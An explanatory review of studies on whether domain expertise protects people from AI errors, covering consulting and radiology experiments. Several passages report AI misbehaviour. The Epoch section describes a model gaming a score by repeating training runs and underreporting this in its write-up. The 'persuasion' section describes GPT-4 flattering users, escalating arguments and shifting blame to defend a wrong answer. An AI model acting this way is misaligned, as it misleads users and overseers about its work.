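# Whether domain expertise protects users from AI errors beyond the model's competence

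## The question and how protection is measured

People in skilled work now take a good deal of advice from AI systems, and some of that advice is wrong. Some users notice the errors and others adopt them, and researchers in medicine, management and computer science have run experiments to find out whether knowing the field makes the difference. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an example of such an error from October 2026. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had leading models do its staff's work, including a small pilot experiment on other AI models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set the token budget (the cap on how much text a model may produce) too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then treated the empty runs as a key finding about what those other models could do.

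A person who has run such experiments knows that a blank answer can mean a cap set too low and has a reason to check the settings, whereas a newcomer sees a percentage with an explanation attached. Epoch's staff caught the mistake, but they were grading the output against a rubric, which most people don't do when they read AI output. It is therefore unclear whether their knowledge would have been enough without the grading. The general question is whether domain expertise, meaning skill in the task's field, protects users from AI errors on tasks the model cannot do. The answer depends a good deal on what counts as protection.

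### Tasks outside a model's competence

A task lies outside a model's competence when the model, in ordinary use, tends to give a wrong answer that looks sound. The definition includes looking sound because nobody needs expertise to recognize a refusal or an error message as a failure.

The boundary between tasks a model can do and tasks it can't does not match human ideas of difficulty. Researchers call this boundary the jagged frontier, which MIT Sloan's *What is the jagged AI frontier?* defines as the "nonintuitive strengths and weaknesses of AI performance relative to human performance" and the way these change over time. The phrase comes from a 2023 experiment with management consultants, whose performance fell by an average of 19 percentage points when they used GPT-4 on a task beyond its capabilities.

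By late 2026 it takes some effort to find simple questions that the best models get wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of questions that most people can answer without special knowledge, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers kept questions that at least one model had failed and at least three out of four people had solved, then grouped each with three close variants to make 136 families of four. The top five of 18 models got between 96% and 98% of questions right on a single try. When a model had to answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each to pass it, those five models passed an average of 85.8% of families. About 73% of all wrong answers were errors of visual perception, mostly miscounts and misjudged positions or directions.

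Across the models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and half from questions it got right on only some tries. A user can often expose a sporadic error by asking again, because the answers will conflict. Asking again may not reveal the error when a model gets a question wrong every time, and these questions are the clearer cases of tasks outside the model's competence.

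Epoch's tests involve a different kind of error from a miscounted mug, which anyone who looks at the picture can catch. Mantell and Stewart write in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that in the October round, the group gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. A later round included newer models, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more, although the two are about level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. On research tasks, the models tended to recycle existing ideas, settle for a first attempt and have trouble picking out the findings that mattered. They also rated their own output above better work by people,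 so asking a model to review itself would not have caught the problem. Expertise could matter most for errors like these, because it takes someone who knows the field to see that a report has led with the wrong finding.

### Why users often cannot tell

A user reading a single answer has little evidence of whether it is right. Kelly and colleagues had another model label the failures. By its labels, Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of them, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. The right answers were not labelled, so these figures cannot show whether doubt is a useful signal of error. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that fluent language may convey more confidence than the content justifies.

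Success on similar questions is also a poor guide. In *Humanity's First Exam*, when one of the top 12 models failed anywhere in a four-question family, it usually failed on only one question (in 61% to 85% of such families, depending on the model) and answered the other three correctly on every try. A careful user who tested the model on those three and then trusted it with the fourth would have encountered the error.

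In longer pieces of work, the problem can be what a write-up leaves out. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch gave two models 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a new way of training AI. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement. The model repeated near-identical training runs, which let random variation produce a better score, and its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing and only for some of the measures. Owen and Bye judge that the write-ups were not directly untrue. A reader who checked them sentence by sentence might have found nothing wrong, and the researchers had to check every result.

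Users may also never find out through their ordinary work that an AI's answer was wrong. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, note that developers mostly optimise AI systems to answer every time, even when the answer is unlikely to be right. They also note that physicians often don't learn how their diagnoses turned out, and that financial advisers may wait months or years to see the results of an investment. Such users can work with an AI system for a long time without learning where it fails.

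What they do learn goes out of date. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 49.7% of the question families in *Humanity's First Exam* under the 16-answer rule, and its successor Fable 5.2 passed 73.7%. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from Epoch's tests because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. The boundary also shifts with settings that a user may not know about. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passed 63.1% of the families at low reasoning effort and 80.5% at high. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. An experiment with GPT-4 is therefore poor evidence of which tasks a model will fail in late 2026, but it can still be good evidence of how people behave when a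 model fails. Most of what researchers know about expertise and AI errors has to be read that way.

### What studies mean by expertise

Studies measure domain expertise by years of practice, specialty, seniority, or unaided accuracy, which is how often a person is right on a set of cases without AI. These measures can easily rank the same people differently. A family doctor with 25 years in practice has more experience than a radiologist two years out of training, but is very likely worse at reading a mammogram. A department head may be the most senior person in the department but read the fewest images.

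Unaided accuracy is the closest measure of skill, but it is subject to regression to the mean. People who score high on one set of cases have usually been lucky as well as skilled, so their scores tend to fall on the next set whether or not they use an AI. A study that selects experts by a test score and then uses the same score as their baseline will overstate how much the AI reduced their accuracy.

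Some researchers measure expertise by asking people how expert they feel. Wolczynski and colleagues did this in an online experiment on personal finance decisions, because they considered people's confidence in their own competence the main driver of who defers to advice. All the advice in the experiment was sound, yet participants who rated themselves as experts accepted less of it as the decisions went on. Wolczynski and colleagues attributed this to the effort of repeatedly weighing the advice against one's own judgement. So if experts in other studies reject more AI suggestions than novices do, they may be spotting errors, or they may only be less willing to take advice.

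Experience with AI tools is separate from all of these. A programmer may use such tools all day and know nothing about mammograms. One also cannot assume that training in AI will replace knowledge of the field or add to it, because Sánchez reviews a trial in which a model's erroneous advice still misled physicians who had taken a course in AI literacy.

Automation bias, an idea Sánchez traces to aviation, is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion instead of checking for oneself, even when the suggestion is wrong. Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Summarizing earlier research, Wolczynski and colleagues write that experts tend towards under-reliance and novices towards over-reliance. That pattern alone would give experts some protection from wrong suggestions, but they would also lose the benefit of the correct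 ones they reject.

To do better than that, a user has to know when to hold firm and when to give way. This takes calibration, which is how closely a person's confidence matches how often they are right. A radiologist who feels 90% sure about a group of images and reads nine in ten of them correctly is well calibrated. She can stand by those readings when the AI disagrees and take its advice more seriously on images where she feels unsure. Sánchez also uses the term for reliance. In calibrated reliance, a clinician forms hypotheses before consulting the system, treats its output as one piece of evidence and looks into any disagreement. At the other end of the scale, the clinician anchors on the output and settles disagreements by deferring to it. Sánchez does not claim that clinicians fall into two such groups.

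### Accuracy under wrong advice, and harm from it

A study that shows people wrong AI suggestions and records their answers can measure protection by how often people answer correctly or by how much the wrong advice lowered their accuracy. The two measures are related by simple algebra.

For cases where the AI is wrong, *a* is people's unaided accuracy, *s* is the share of their right answers that they abandon after seeing the advice, and *r* is the share of their wrong answers that they correct. Wrong advice can lead to a correction by prompting a second look. For example, a doctor who has settled on one wrong diagnosis may see the AI propose a different wrong one, think again and reach the correct one. There is much less scope for this in a yes-or-no task, where wrong advice can only agree with a wrong answer.

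People end up right in two ways, by keeping a right answer or by repairing a wrong one:

accuracy under wrong advice = *a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*r*

Harm from wrong advice is unaided accuracy minus that figure, on the same cases. Most of the terms cancel, which leaves:

harm = *a* × *s* − (1 − *a*) × *r*

In an invented example with *r* set to zero, a novice who would be right on 50% of cases working alone (*a* = 0.5) abandons 60% of those right answers (*s* = 0.6). The novice is then right on 0.5 × 0.4, or 20% of cases, a loss of 30 percentage points. An expert who would be right on 90% of cases working alone (*a* = 0.9) is harder to sway and abandons 40% of those right answers (*s* = 0.4). The expert is then right on 0.9 × 0.6, or 54% of cases, a loss of 36 points.

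So the expert resists the wrong advice better and is right more than twice as often afterward, yet loses more accuracy to it, because the expert had more right answers to lose. A novice who starts at 50% can lose at most 50 points, while an expert who starts at 90% can lose 90. To lose less than the novice's 30 points, this expert would have to abandon fewer than one in three right answers, because 0.9 × 1/3 is 30 points. Repairs make little difference, since an expert with only 10% of answers wrong can regain at most 10 points through *r*.

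Which measure to use depends on the question. A hospital deciding who should read scans alongside an AI system that sometimes makes mistakes should care about accuracy under wrong advice, and in the example it should choose the expert. If the hospital already employs experts and is deciding whether to give them the system, it should look at harm, along with the gains from right advice. A psychologist who wants to know whether knowledge makes people harder to sway would look at *s* alone. One study can therefore report that experts are better protected and another that they are not, and both can be correct about the same behaviour.

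The figures a study can report depend on whether and when it collects unaided answers. If participants answer, see the AI's suggestion, then answer again, researchers can count abandoned and repaired answers directly. If the suggestion is on the screen from the start, researchers need unaided answers to the same cases from a comparison group or an earlier session, and they can calculate only the net harm. Without any unaided answers, they can report only accuracy under wrong advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals whose accuracy fell significantly below baseline when the AI was wrong, which is a finding of harm. It also cites evidence that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with incorrect AI output more often than others do. That finding is about their final answers, and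 some of those trainees would have been wrong without the AI.

Harm is measured only on cases where the AI errs, so its practical importance depends on how common those cases are. Multiplying harm by the AI's error rate gives the number of right answers lost per 100 cases of all kinds. In a mammography experiment that Sánchez reviews, the simulated AI system was wrong on 12 of 40 cases, or 30%. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model in *Humanity's First Exam*, was wrong on about 2% of single tries. The 2% figure illustrates how much the rate matters, but it isn't an estimate for medicine or any other profession, since Kelly and colleagues used everyday questions that they had picked because some model had answered them wrongly.

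| Invented user | Unaided accuracy | Accuracy under wrong advice | Harm | Right answers lost per 100 cases, AI wrong on 30% | Right answers lost per 100 cases, AI wrong on 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 50% | 20% | 30 points | 9.0 | 0.6 |
| Expert | 90% | 54% | 36 points | 10.8 | 0.7 |

With the lower error rate, the expert's loss falls from about 11 answers in 100 to less than one. This calculation assumes that people treat a system that is rarely wrong the same way as one that is often wrong, which is doubtful because a long run of good advice gives them less reason to check. But even an expert who gave up every right answer when the AI was wrong would lose only 1.8 answers per 100 at a 2% error rate. Whether that loss is tolerable depends on the task, since a lost answer that is a nuisance in drafting could be a missed cancer in screening.

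These figures also omit the benefit of correct advice. If the AI is right on the other 98 cases, and both users have the same unaided accuracy on them as before, it could correct 49 wrong answers for the novice and about ten for the expert. Such a system could easily benefit both users overall, and the novice more, while still harming the expert more than the novice whenever it errs.

### Planted errors and natural errors

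To show people wrong advice, researchers either write it themselves and present it as AI output (a planted error) or use a mistake that a real AI system made on its own (a natural error).

*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* describes how its researchers planted errors. They gave GPT-4 a medical reference book and had it draft short fictional cases with diagnoses and recommendations, including deliberately incorrect recommendations where the design called for them. A physician then confirmed that each recommendation was right or wrong as intended. The cases concerned common adult complaints, and the researchers meant them to be understandable without subspecialty knowledge.

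That last choice is sensible in a study of many clinicians, but it partly determines the result. Most competent people know the right answer on ordinary cases, so *a* is high and the experiment mainly tests *s*, whether a person who knows the right answer sticks to it when a machine disagrees. A specialist's additional knowledge makes little difference on such cases. The researchers also decide how plausible the error looks, and it may not resemble the mistakes that real systems make.

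The case that causes a natural error may be hard for people too. A faint shadow that an imaging system misses, for example, may be faint to radiologists as well. On such cases *a* is lower for everybody, and *s* may well be higher, since *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more as AI output becomes harder to verify. Suppose *s* stays the same, but the expert from the earlier example is right unaided on only 50% of these cases and the novice on 40%. The expert then ends up right on 30%, a loss of 20 points, and the novice on 16%, a loss of 24. The expert is right far less often than on the ordinary cases but now loses less than the novice, even though neither has become easier or harder to sway.

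Some evidence suggests that natural errors need not fall where people are weak. In *Humanity's First Exam*, models tended to do better on the kinds of question that people did worse on, with a rank correlation of −0.64 across 19 categories. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models nearly always solved, and did well at counting objects and reading text in images, which were among the models' weakest categories. If professional work followed this pattern, experts would meet natural errors mostly on cases they could have got right by themselves, and would have a lot to lose by deferring. However, the people were answering everyday questions, and at least one model had already failed each question they saw, so Kelly and colleagues treat only the ordering of the categories as comparable. An image-reading system trained on radiologists' labels could well share their blind spots.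 Each field therefore needs its own measurement of *a* on the cases its AI systems actually get wrong.

Such measurements are hard to obtain when the systems are accurate. The mammography experiment included 12 planted errors among 40 cases. To collect 12 natural errors from a system that is wrong 2% of the time, researchers would need about 600 cases, and every participant would have to read them all.

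## Consultants given a task GPT-4 got wrong

Researchers can study real AI mistakes without searching hundreds of cases for them, by building a case that an AI system is likely to get wrong and letting people use the system on it. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that did this with management consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG). The phrase "jagged frontier" comes from this experiment, which ran in May and June 2023 with GPT-4, the most capable model available at the time. GPT-4's wrong answers were natural errors, since nobody wrote them for it, but the researchers had chosen the case to produce them.

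The 758 participants were about 7% of BCG's rank-and-file consultants. Around half of them developed ideas for a new shoe, which GPT-4 was good at. In this group, those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the questions than those without it, worked 25.1% faster and got higher marks for quality. The other 373 took a case designed to be beyond GPT-4. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that people may be especially prone to over-reliance when an AI does very well on neighbouring tasks. The experiment did not test this directly, because no one did both kinds of work, so the consultants on the hard case had not just seen GPT-4 succeed at an easier one.

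### The brand case

The case concerned a fictional clothing company with separate brands for men, women and children. The chief executive wanted to know which brand to invest in to increase revenue. Consultants had up to an hour to write a memo of 500 to 750 words that chose a brand, gave reasons and suggested ways to improve it. They worked from a spreadsheet of each brand's financial data and interviews with company insiders.

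The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interviews contained details that changed what its figures meant. A consultant who read both carefully could find the right brand. GPT-4 tended to recommend a wrong one even when given the interviews, the figures and the instructions.

BCG and the researchers started with the kind of case the firm uses in job interviews and tried several versions to find a task "at which knowledge workers would excel but AI would struggle". Consultants working alone would therefore usually be right, so a wrong answer from GPT-4 could greatly reduce their accuracy.

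Every consultant first did a similar case without AI, identifying which of the company's sales channels had the most potential for growth. The researchers then randomly assigned the consultants to three groups for the brand case. One group had no AI, another could use GPT-4 through a chat tool that worked much like ChatGPT, and the third had the same tool plus videos and documents on how to prompt it well.

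BCG commended the top 20% of performers to their supervisors and denied the bottom 5% recognition that counted towards annual bonuses. The consultants were free to ignore GPT-4's output, although 97.6% of those with access to the tool across both halves of the experiment used it at least once.

### Accuracy, time and polish

BCG consultants marked each recommendation right or wrong. Graders also scored how coherent and persuasive each memo was on a scale of 1 to 10. These graders were business students and BCG consultants from outside the experiment, and they did not know which brand was correct. Dell’Acqua and colleagues report these averages:

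| Group | Consultants | Correct brand | Time spent | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 129 | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 119 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and prompting overview | 125 | 60.0% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

Across the two groups that had GPT-4, the share of correct answers was 19 percentage points lower than in the group without it.

The score of the group without AI estimates unaided accuracy, so the harm is the gap between that score and each of the other groups' scores. The gap is about 14 points for GPT-4 alone and 24.5 points for GPT-4 with the overview. This is the harm from having access to GPT-4 rather than from receiving a wrong answer, because consultants wrote their own prompts and GPT-4 may have led some of them to the right brand.

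Among consultants who would have chosen the right brand without GPT-4, at least 16% chose wrong in the group given only GPT-4, and at least 29% did in the group also given the overview. These figures assume that GPT-4 corrected nobody who would have been wrong without it. If it corrected some people, the shares were higher. Most consultants in both groups still chose the right brand.

These figures come from one case that the researchers built to make GPT-4 fail, so they don't show how often consultants meet such errors at work. On a harder case that only half of the consultants could solve alone, losing the same 29% of right answers would have lowered accuracy by 14.5 percentage points instead of 24.5.

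The prompting overview may have made consultants less accurate. The group that had it was right about 11 percentage points less often than the group with GPT-4 alone, but the difference is significant only at the 10% level, so it could well be chance. On the shoe questions, the overview slightly improved the quality of the work. Both results would make sense if it encouraged consultants to hand more of the job to GPT-4, and those who had it did finish the brand case about five minutes sooner. There is no sign that it helped them notice the error, and the trial of physicians who had taken an AI literacy course, mentioned earlier, is no more encouraging.

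Consultants with GPT-4 submitted their memos after about half of the allotted hour on average, and BCG did not reward speed. They had time to go back to the interviews, so lack of time does not explain why so many missed the right answer. Dell'Acqua and colleagues attribute the drop in correct answers to over-reliance, which the lead author had earlier studied in an experiment with recruiters. The shorter times fit that explanation, but they don't show that haste caused the mistakes, because accepting GPT-4's answer would make a consultant both finish early and get the task wrong.

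GPT-4 also made the wrong memos better written. Among consultants who chose a wrong brand, those without AI averaged 5.3 for coherence. GPT-4 added between 1.4 and 1.8 points, after adjusting for background and scores on the earlier case. A wrong memo written with GPT-4 therefore scored around 7, while a correct memo written without it averaged about 6. A manager who judged the memos by how well they argued would often have preferred the wrong one. The graders' job was to score the argument, not to look for the mistake, so these scores don't show that their expertise failed them.

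### Experience and skill within the firm

The consultants were working in their own field, but their skill was not enough to keep GPT-4 from leading many of them to the wrong brand. BCG accepts about 1% of applicants and uses some forms of these tasks to choose them. Dell'Acqua and colleagues surveyed 11 of the firm's managing directors and partners, who confirmed that the skills involved matter for hiring and promotion.

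However, the consultants' expertise was in analysing business cases, and they may have known nothing about selling clothes. Someone with years of experience in fashion retail might have been quicker to doubt GPT-4's recommendation. The experiment also had no group from outside consulting, so its results cannot show how much the consultants' training helped them. Picking a brand at random would give the right answer a third of the time, so even the 60% in the worst-performing group may be far better than outsiders would have managed with the same tool.

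Differences among the consultants provide some evidence on whether expertise protects against AI errors. About half had been at BCG for a year or less, and they were correct about 12 percentage points less often than the rest. Consultants who had got the earlier case right without AI were correct on the brand case 11 or 12 points more often than those who had got it wrong. Both figures adjust for each consultant's group and several background characteristics.

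Both figures are averages over all the groups, including the one that had no AI, so they don't show that experience and skill protected people from GPT-4's error. More experienced and more skilled consultants may be better at cases like this with or without AI. They could be right more often and still lose as much accuracy as other consultants by using GPT-4.

Three invented patterns show how different the harm could be. In each, half of the consultants are newcomers, and everyone with GPT-4 is treated as one group. All three match the experiment's overall accuracy and an average gap of about 12 points.

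| Invented pattern | Newcomers: no AI | Newcomers: GPT-4 | Newcomers: harm | Longer-serving: no AI | Longer-serving: GPT-4 | Longer-serving: harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same gap with and without AI | 78.5% | 59.2% | 19.3 points | 90.5% | 71.2% | 19.3 points |
| Gap only with AI | 84.5% | 56.2% | 28.3 points | 84.5% | 74.2% | 10.3 points |
| Larger gap without AI | 72.5% | 62.2% | 10.3 points | 96.5% | 68.2% | 28.3 points |

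If the accuracy gap between experienced consultants and newcomers appeared only with AI, experience reduced the harm by almost two thirds. If the gap was larger without AI, experienced consultants lost nearly three times as much accuracy as newcomers. Distinguishing these patterns requires the accuracy of newcomers and longer-serving consultants within each group. The paper and its online appendix do not give this breakdown or report a test of whether experience or unaided skill reduced the harm.

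Even such a test could easily have missed a moderate protective effect of experience, though it could have detected a very large one. About 65 newcomers and 65 longer-serving consultants worked without AI, and about 120 of each worked with it. With groups of that size, the margin of error on the difference in harm would be about 17 points either way.

Tenure at BCG is also a rough measure of experience. A newcomer may have spent years at another firm, and someone in their second year at BCG is hardly a veteran. Dell'Acqua and colleagues note that all participants were early in their careers and that more experienced managers might behave differently. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about partners with 20 years of practice. Performance on the earlier case is closer to a measure of skill, but one right or wrong answer can easily reflect luck.

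Native English speakers were correct about 10 percentage points less often than other consultants, even though the materials were in English. Differences like this may reflect which offices people worked in or how they came to join the firm. The same could be true of part of the tenure gap, which is another reason to interpret it cautiously.

The experiment also leaves open whether familiarity with AI tools made participants easier or harder to mislead. The researchers asked participants how often they used ChatGPT and how well they understood language models. Adjusting for the answers barely changed the estimated harm, but this shows only that differences in familiarity between the groups don't explain the result.

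The paper compares consultants by skill on the shoe questions, where GPT-4 was helpful. Those who had scored in the bottom half on an earlier unaided task gained more than those in the top half. Regression to the mean probably accounts for some of this difference, since the comparison includes only people who had GPT-4. Even so, weaker consultants may benefit most when GPT-4 is right without being more or less vulnerable when it is wrong. Earlier research on who gains from AI is mixed. In one study of law exams, the stronger students did worse with AI, while in a study of small-business owners in Kenya, the weaker performers did worse.

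### How the consultants used GPT-4

Two further studies looked at how 244 consultants, the same number as in the two GPT-4 groups combined, used GPT-4 on the brand case. Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues (2026) sorted them by working style in *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?*

About 60% of the consultants who had GPT-4 were "cyborgs", who worked back and forth with it at every stage. Another 27% were "self-automators", who gave it the whole job and changed little or nothing in the result. The other 14% were "centaurs", who did the analysis themselves and asked GPT-4 for help with particular steps. *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes a consultant who asked GPT-4 how to calculate a market's growth rate, then used the formula in Excel. Of the self-automators, 44% submitted GPT-4's output unchanged, or about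 one in eight of all the consultants who had the tool.

Centaurs recommended the right brand more often than either of the other groups. This result bears on expertise because a centaur's answer depends mostly on the centaur's own analysis. GPT-4 chose the wrong brand, but centaurs used it for parts of the job that it could do, such as writing a formula for growth rates, which is easy to check and unlikely to be wrong.

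Still, the result is hard to interpret because the consultants chose how to work. Those who were good at such cases, or who had already spotted the clue in the interviews, had less reason to hand over the analysis, so their skill could explain both their style and their accuracy. Caution may also have played a part, since Walsh reports in *3 ways to use AI* that some centaurs were deliberately trying not to depend on AI too much. The group was small, at about 34 people, and Candelon and colleagues do not give its accuracy as a percentage or compare its experience with that of the other groups. Researchers would have to assign the style at random to find out whether the style itself protects people.

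### Consultants who challenged the answer

Expertise might help most by making a person suspicious of a wrong answer. The person then has to check the answer, and many users would naturally ask the AI. Candelon and colleagues found that "cyborgs", consultants who worked closely with GPT-4 throughout the task, sometimes did this and were convinced by its confident arguments for the wrong brand.

Randazzo, Joshi and colleagues examined these exchanges in a working paper, *GenAI as a Power Persuader*. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, describes how they used the chat logs to classify GPT-4's replies to consultants who questioned its output. When a consultant first asked for clarification or pointed out a problem, GPT-4 typically added statistics and other information to support its original recommendation. If the consultant persisted, its replies became more apologetic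 and flattering, with assurances about effort and openness, but the recommendation stayed the same. After further questions, GPT-4 used a wider mixture of arguments, claims to credibility and friendly language.

Some of GPT-4's replies shifted the blame to the consultant. In one, it apologised for the confusion and added that the consultant did not seem to have provided any financial data. In others, it agreed with the consultant's assessment or spoke of what "we" should do, as if it and the consultant were partners. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that the volume of data and analysis, much of it unrequested, could overwhelm consultants and lead them to override their own judgement.

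Published accounts of this study give different numbers. Walsh refers to 72 consultants, and Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, to 244. Skills4Good AI, a company that sells AI training to professionals, gives 244 consultants and 132 attempts at validation. Most likely, 244 consultants had GPT-4, and 72 of them challenged its output a total of 132 times. The figure of 132 is the least certain because it comes from the training company's newsletter. According to the newsletter, GPT-4 escalated every time, but Walsh writes only that it often did.

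Walsh also gives a total of 4,339 prompts, which probably came from all 244 consultants, at about 18 each. If they had come from the 72 alone, each person would have written about 60 prompts on a task that took most people around half an hour.

If this reading is right, only about 30% of the consultants with GPT-4 challenged it in the chat. The other 70% did not necessarily trust it, since some may have checked its answer against the spreadsheet and the interviews, which the logs would not show. That would have been a better test, because the interviews contained the information that contradicted GPT-4, while asking GPT-4 to defend its answer mostly gave consultants more reasons to believe it.

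Randazzo and colleagues' findings suggest how an expert could rightly doubt GPT-4 at first and still end up wrong, but they do not show how often this happened. The accounts give no figure for how many of the 72 chose the right brand in the end, so those who challenged GPT-4 may have done better than those who didn't, even if some gave in. They also do not compare newcomers with longer-serving consultants. It is therefore unknown how much of the 19-point drop came from these arguments.

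Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, told Walsh that systems like GPT-4 flatter users and argue back because they are built for "adoption and stickiness". That explanation is less certain than the behaviour itself, because the chat logs show what GPT-4 wrote under pressure but not which part of its training was responsible.

Downes (2026), who writes about learning and technology, objects that the research is out of date because it used the 2023 version of GPT-4. He also doubts that the brand case has a correct answer. He argues that a business student might reasonably defend a recommendation against a professor who disagreed, and he is not surprised that a language model does the same when asked to justify its answer.

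His doubt about the correct answer is partly reasonable, since BCG decided which brand was right. But 84.5% of the consultants who worked without AI chose that brand from the same documents, which would be surprising if the evidence did not favour it. Someone who rejects BCG's answer still has to explain why far fewer consultants reached it when they had GPT-4.

The age of the model is a more serious problem for the study of the arguments than for the main experiment. Dell’Acqua and colleagues accept that a new model can bring any given task within the frontier, and a current one might well solve the brand case. Their result would still be evidence of how trained people respond to a plausible wrong answer. But the pattern of escalating replies describes GPT-4, and later models may respond differently when a user objects. A model that always gave way to objections would not be a reliable check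 either, because it would agree with an expert's mistaken doubts as readily as with sound ones.

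## Image readers given deliberately wrong suggestions

The consulting experiment did not show how much accuracy newcomers and longer-serving staff each lost to GPT-4. Radiology researchers have come closer to measuring this kind of difference, because they can give the same images to readers at different career stages. In a typical experiment, each scan comes with a suggestion presented as an AI system's, and some of the suggestions are deliberately wrong. The researchers know the correct reading of every scan, so they can count how often each group follows the right suggestions and how often it follows the wrong ones.

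Both counts matter, because a reader who rejects every suggestion avoids the errors but loses the good advice as well.

### Mammograms with a supposed AI grade

The best-known experiment of this kind is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the study mentioned earlier for its 12 planted errors. In it, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for findings in breast images. The main categories are 1 (nothing to report), 2 (benign), 3 (probably benign), 4 (suspicious) and 5 (very likely cancer). The grade largely determines the next step, though it is not a diagnosis. A woman graded 1 or 2 normally returns to routine screening, a 3 usually means another scan within months, and a 4 or 5 usually means a biopsy.

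The readers believed that a new AI product had produced the suggested grades. The grades were right for the first ten mammograms, which gave the readers a reason to trust them, but wrong for 12 of the next 40. *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), gives the size of each group and reports that the most senior group averaged more than 15 years of experience.

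| Readers | Number | Correct grade, right suggestion | Correct grade, wrong suggestion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

Every group did far worse when the suggestion was wrong. Of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions, the very experienced readers graded five or six correctly on average, and the inexperienced readers two or three. The size of this advantage is uncertain because there were only five very experienced readers. The averages and spreads that Dratsch and colleagues report put it between 13 and 39 percentage points, so it is unlikely to be chance.

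The senior readers got this advantage by rejecting suggestions selectively, not by being stubborn. They chose a different grade about 18% of the time when the suggestion was right, slightly less often than the inexperienced readers (20%), and at least 45.5% of the time when it was wrong. The inexperienced readers' scores look like those of people who could hardly tell right suggestions from wrong ones. Someone who accepted four in five suggestions at random would be right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and at most 20% of the time when it was wrong. The inexperienced readers may have been a little more discerning than that, because some of them could have rejected a wrong grade and then picked another wrong one.

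Experience also made readers less likely to follow suggestions that were too high, an error that can send a healthy woman for a biopsy. Dratsch and colleagues scored readers on this tendency, and the average was 4.0 for inexperienced readers, 2.4 for moderately experienced readers and 1.2 for very experienced readers.

However, these results cannot show how much the wrong suggestions lowered accuracy, because all 50 mammograms came with a suggestion and there is no unaided accuracy to compare with. The gap in the table combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the benefit from right ones. For instance, if inexperienced readers would have graded half of the mammograms correctly by themselves, about 30 points of their 60-point gap would be harm and the other 30 would be benefit.

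On the misleading mammograms, the very experienced readers scored 25.7 points higher than the inexperienced ones. They therefore lost less accuracy than the inexperienced readers, unless their lead would have been more than 25.7 points when working alone. A lead that large is possible, since choosing the exact category is difficult and inexperienced readers may be much worse at it without help.

### False alarms on brain scans

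*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) did include readings without AI. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst, on 20 scans of the brain's arteries. Each radiologist read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with commercial detection software and once without.

The errors were the software's own, but the researchers chose the scans so that half contained a false alarm, where the software had marked something harmless, such as a looping vessel, as an aneurysm. They also showed the readers five correct examples beforehand to build trust, and told them to look at the software's marks before the original images.

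Readers rated each section of artery from 1 (certainly no aneurysm) to 4 (certainly an aneurysm). There were ten false alarms and three readers at each level of experience, which makes 30 ratings per group:

| Readers | Rated "certainly no aneurysm" without AI | Same, with the false alarm | Follow-up MRI scans recommended without AI | Same, with the false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents with up to a year of neuroradiology | 63.3% | 23.3% | 9 | 21 |
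| Certified radiologists | 60.0% | 46.7% | 7 | 9 |
| Certified neuroradiologists | 63.3% | 63.3% | 8 | 6 |

Without AI, the three groups were about equally likely to dismiss these harmless features with certainty. The wrong suggestions reduced such dismissals by 40 percentage points among the residents, 13 among the certified radiologists and not at all among the neuroradiologists. The residents therefore lost more because they were easier to sway, not because they had more right answers to lose.

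Each group's 30 ratings came from only three readers, so they are not 30 independent results. The residents' figure fell by 12 ratings, and since each resident rated only ten false alarms, at least two of them must have contributed to the drop. But three other neuroradiologists might well have been less steady. The changes among the certified radiologists and the neuroradiologists were not statistically significant, but with so few readers, that does not rule out a moderate effect.

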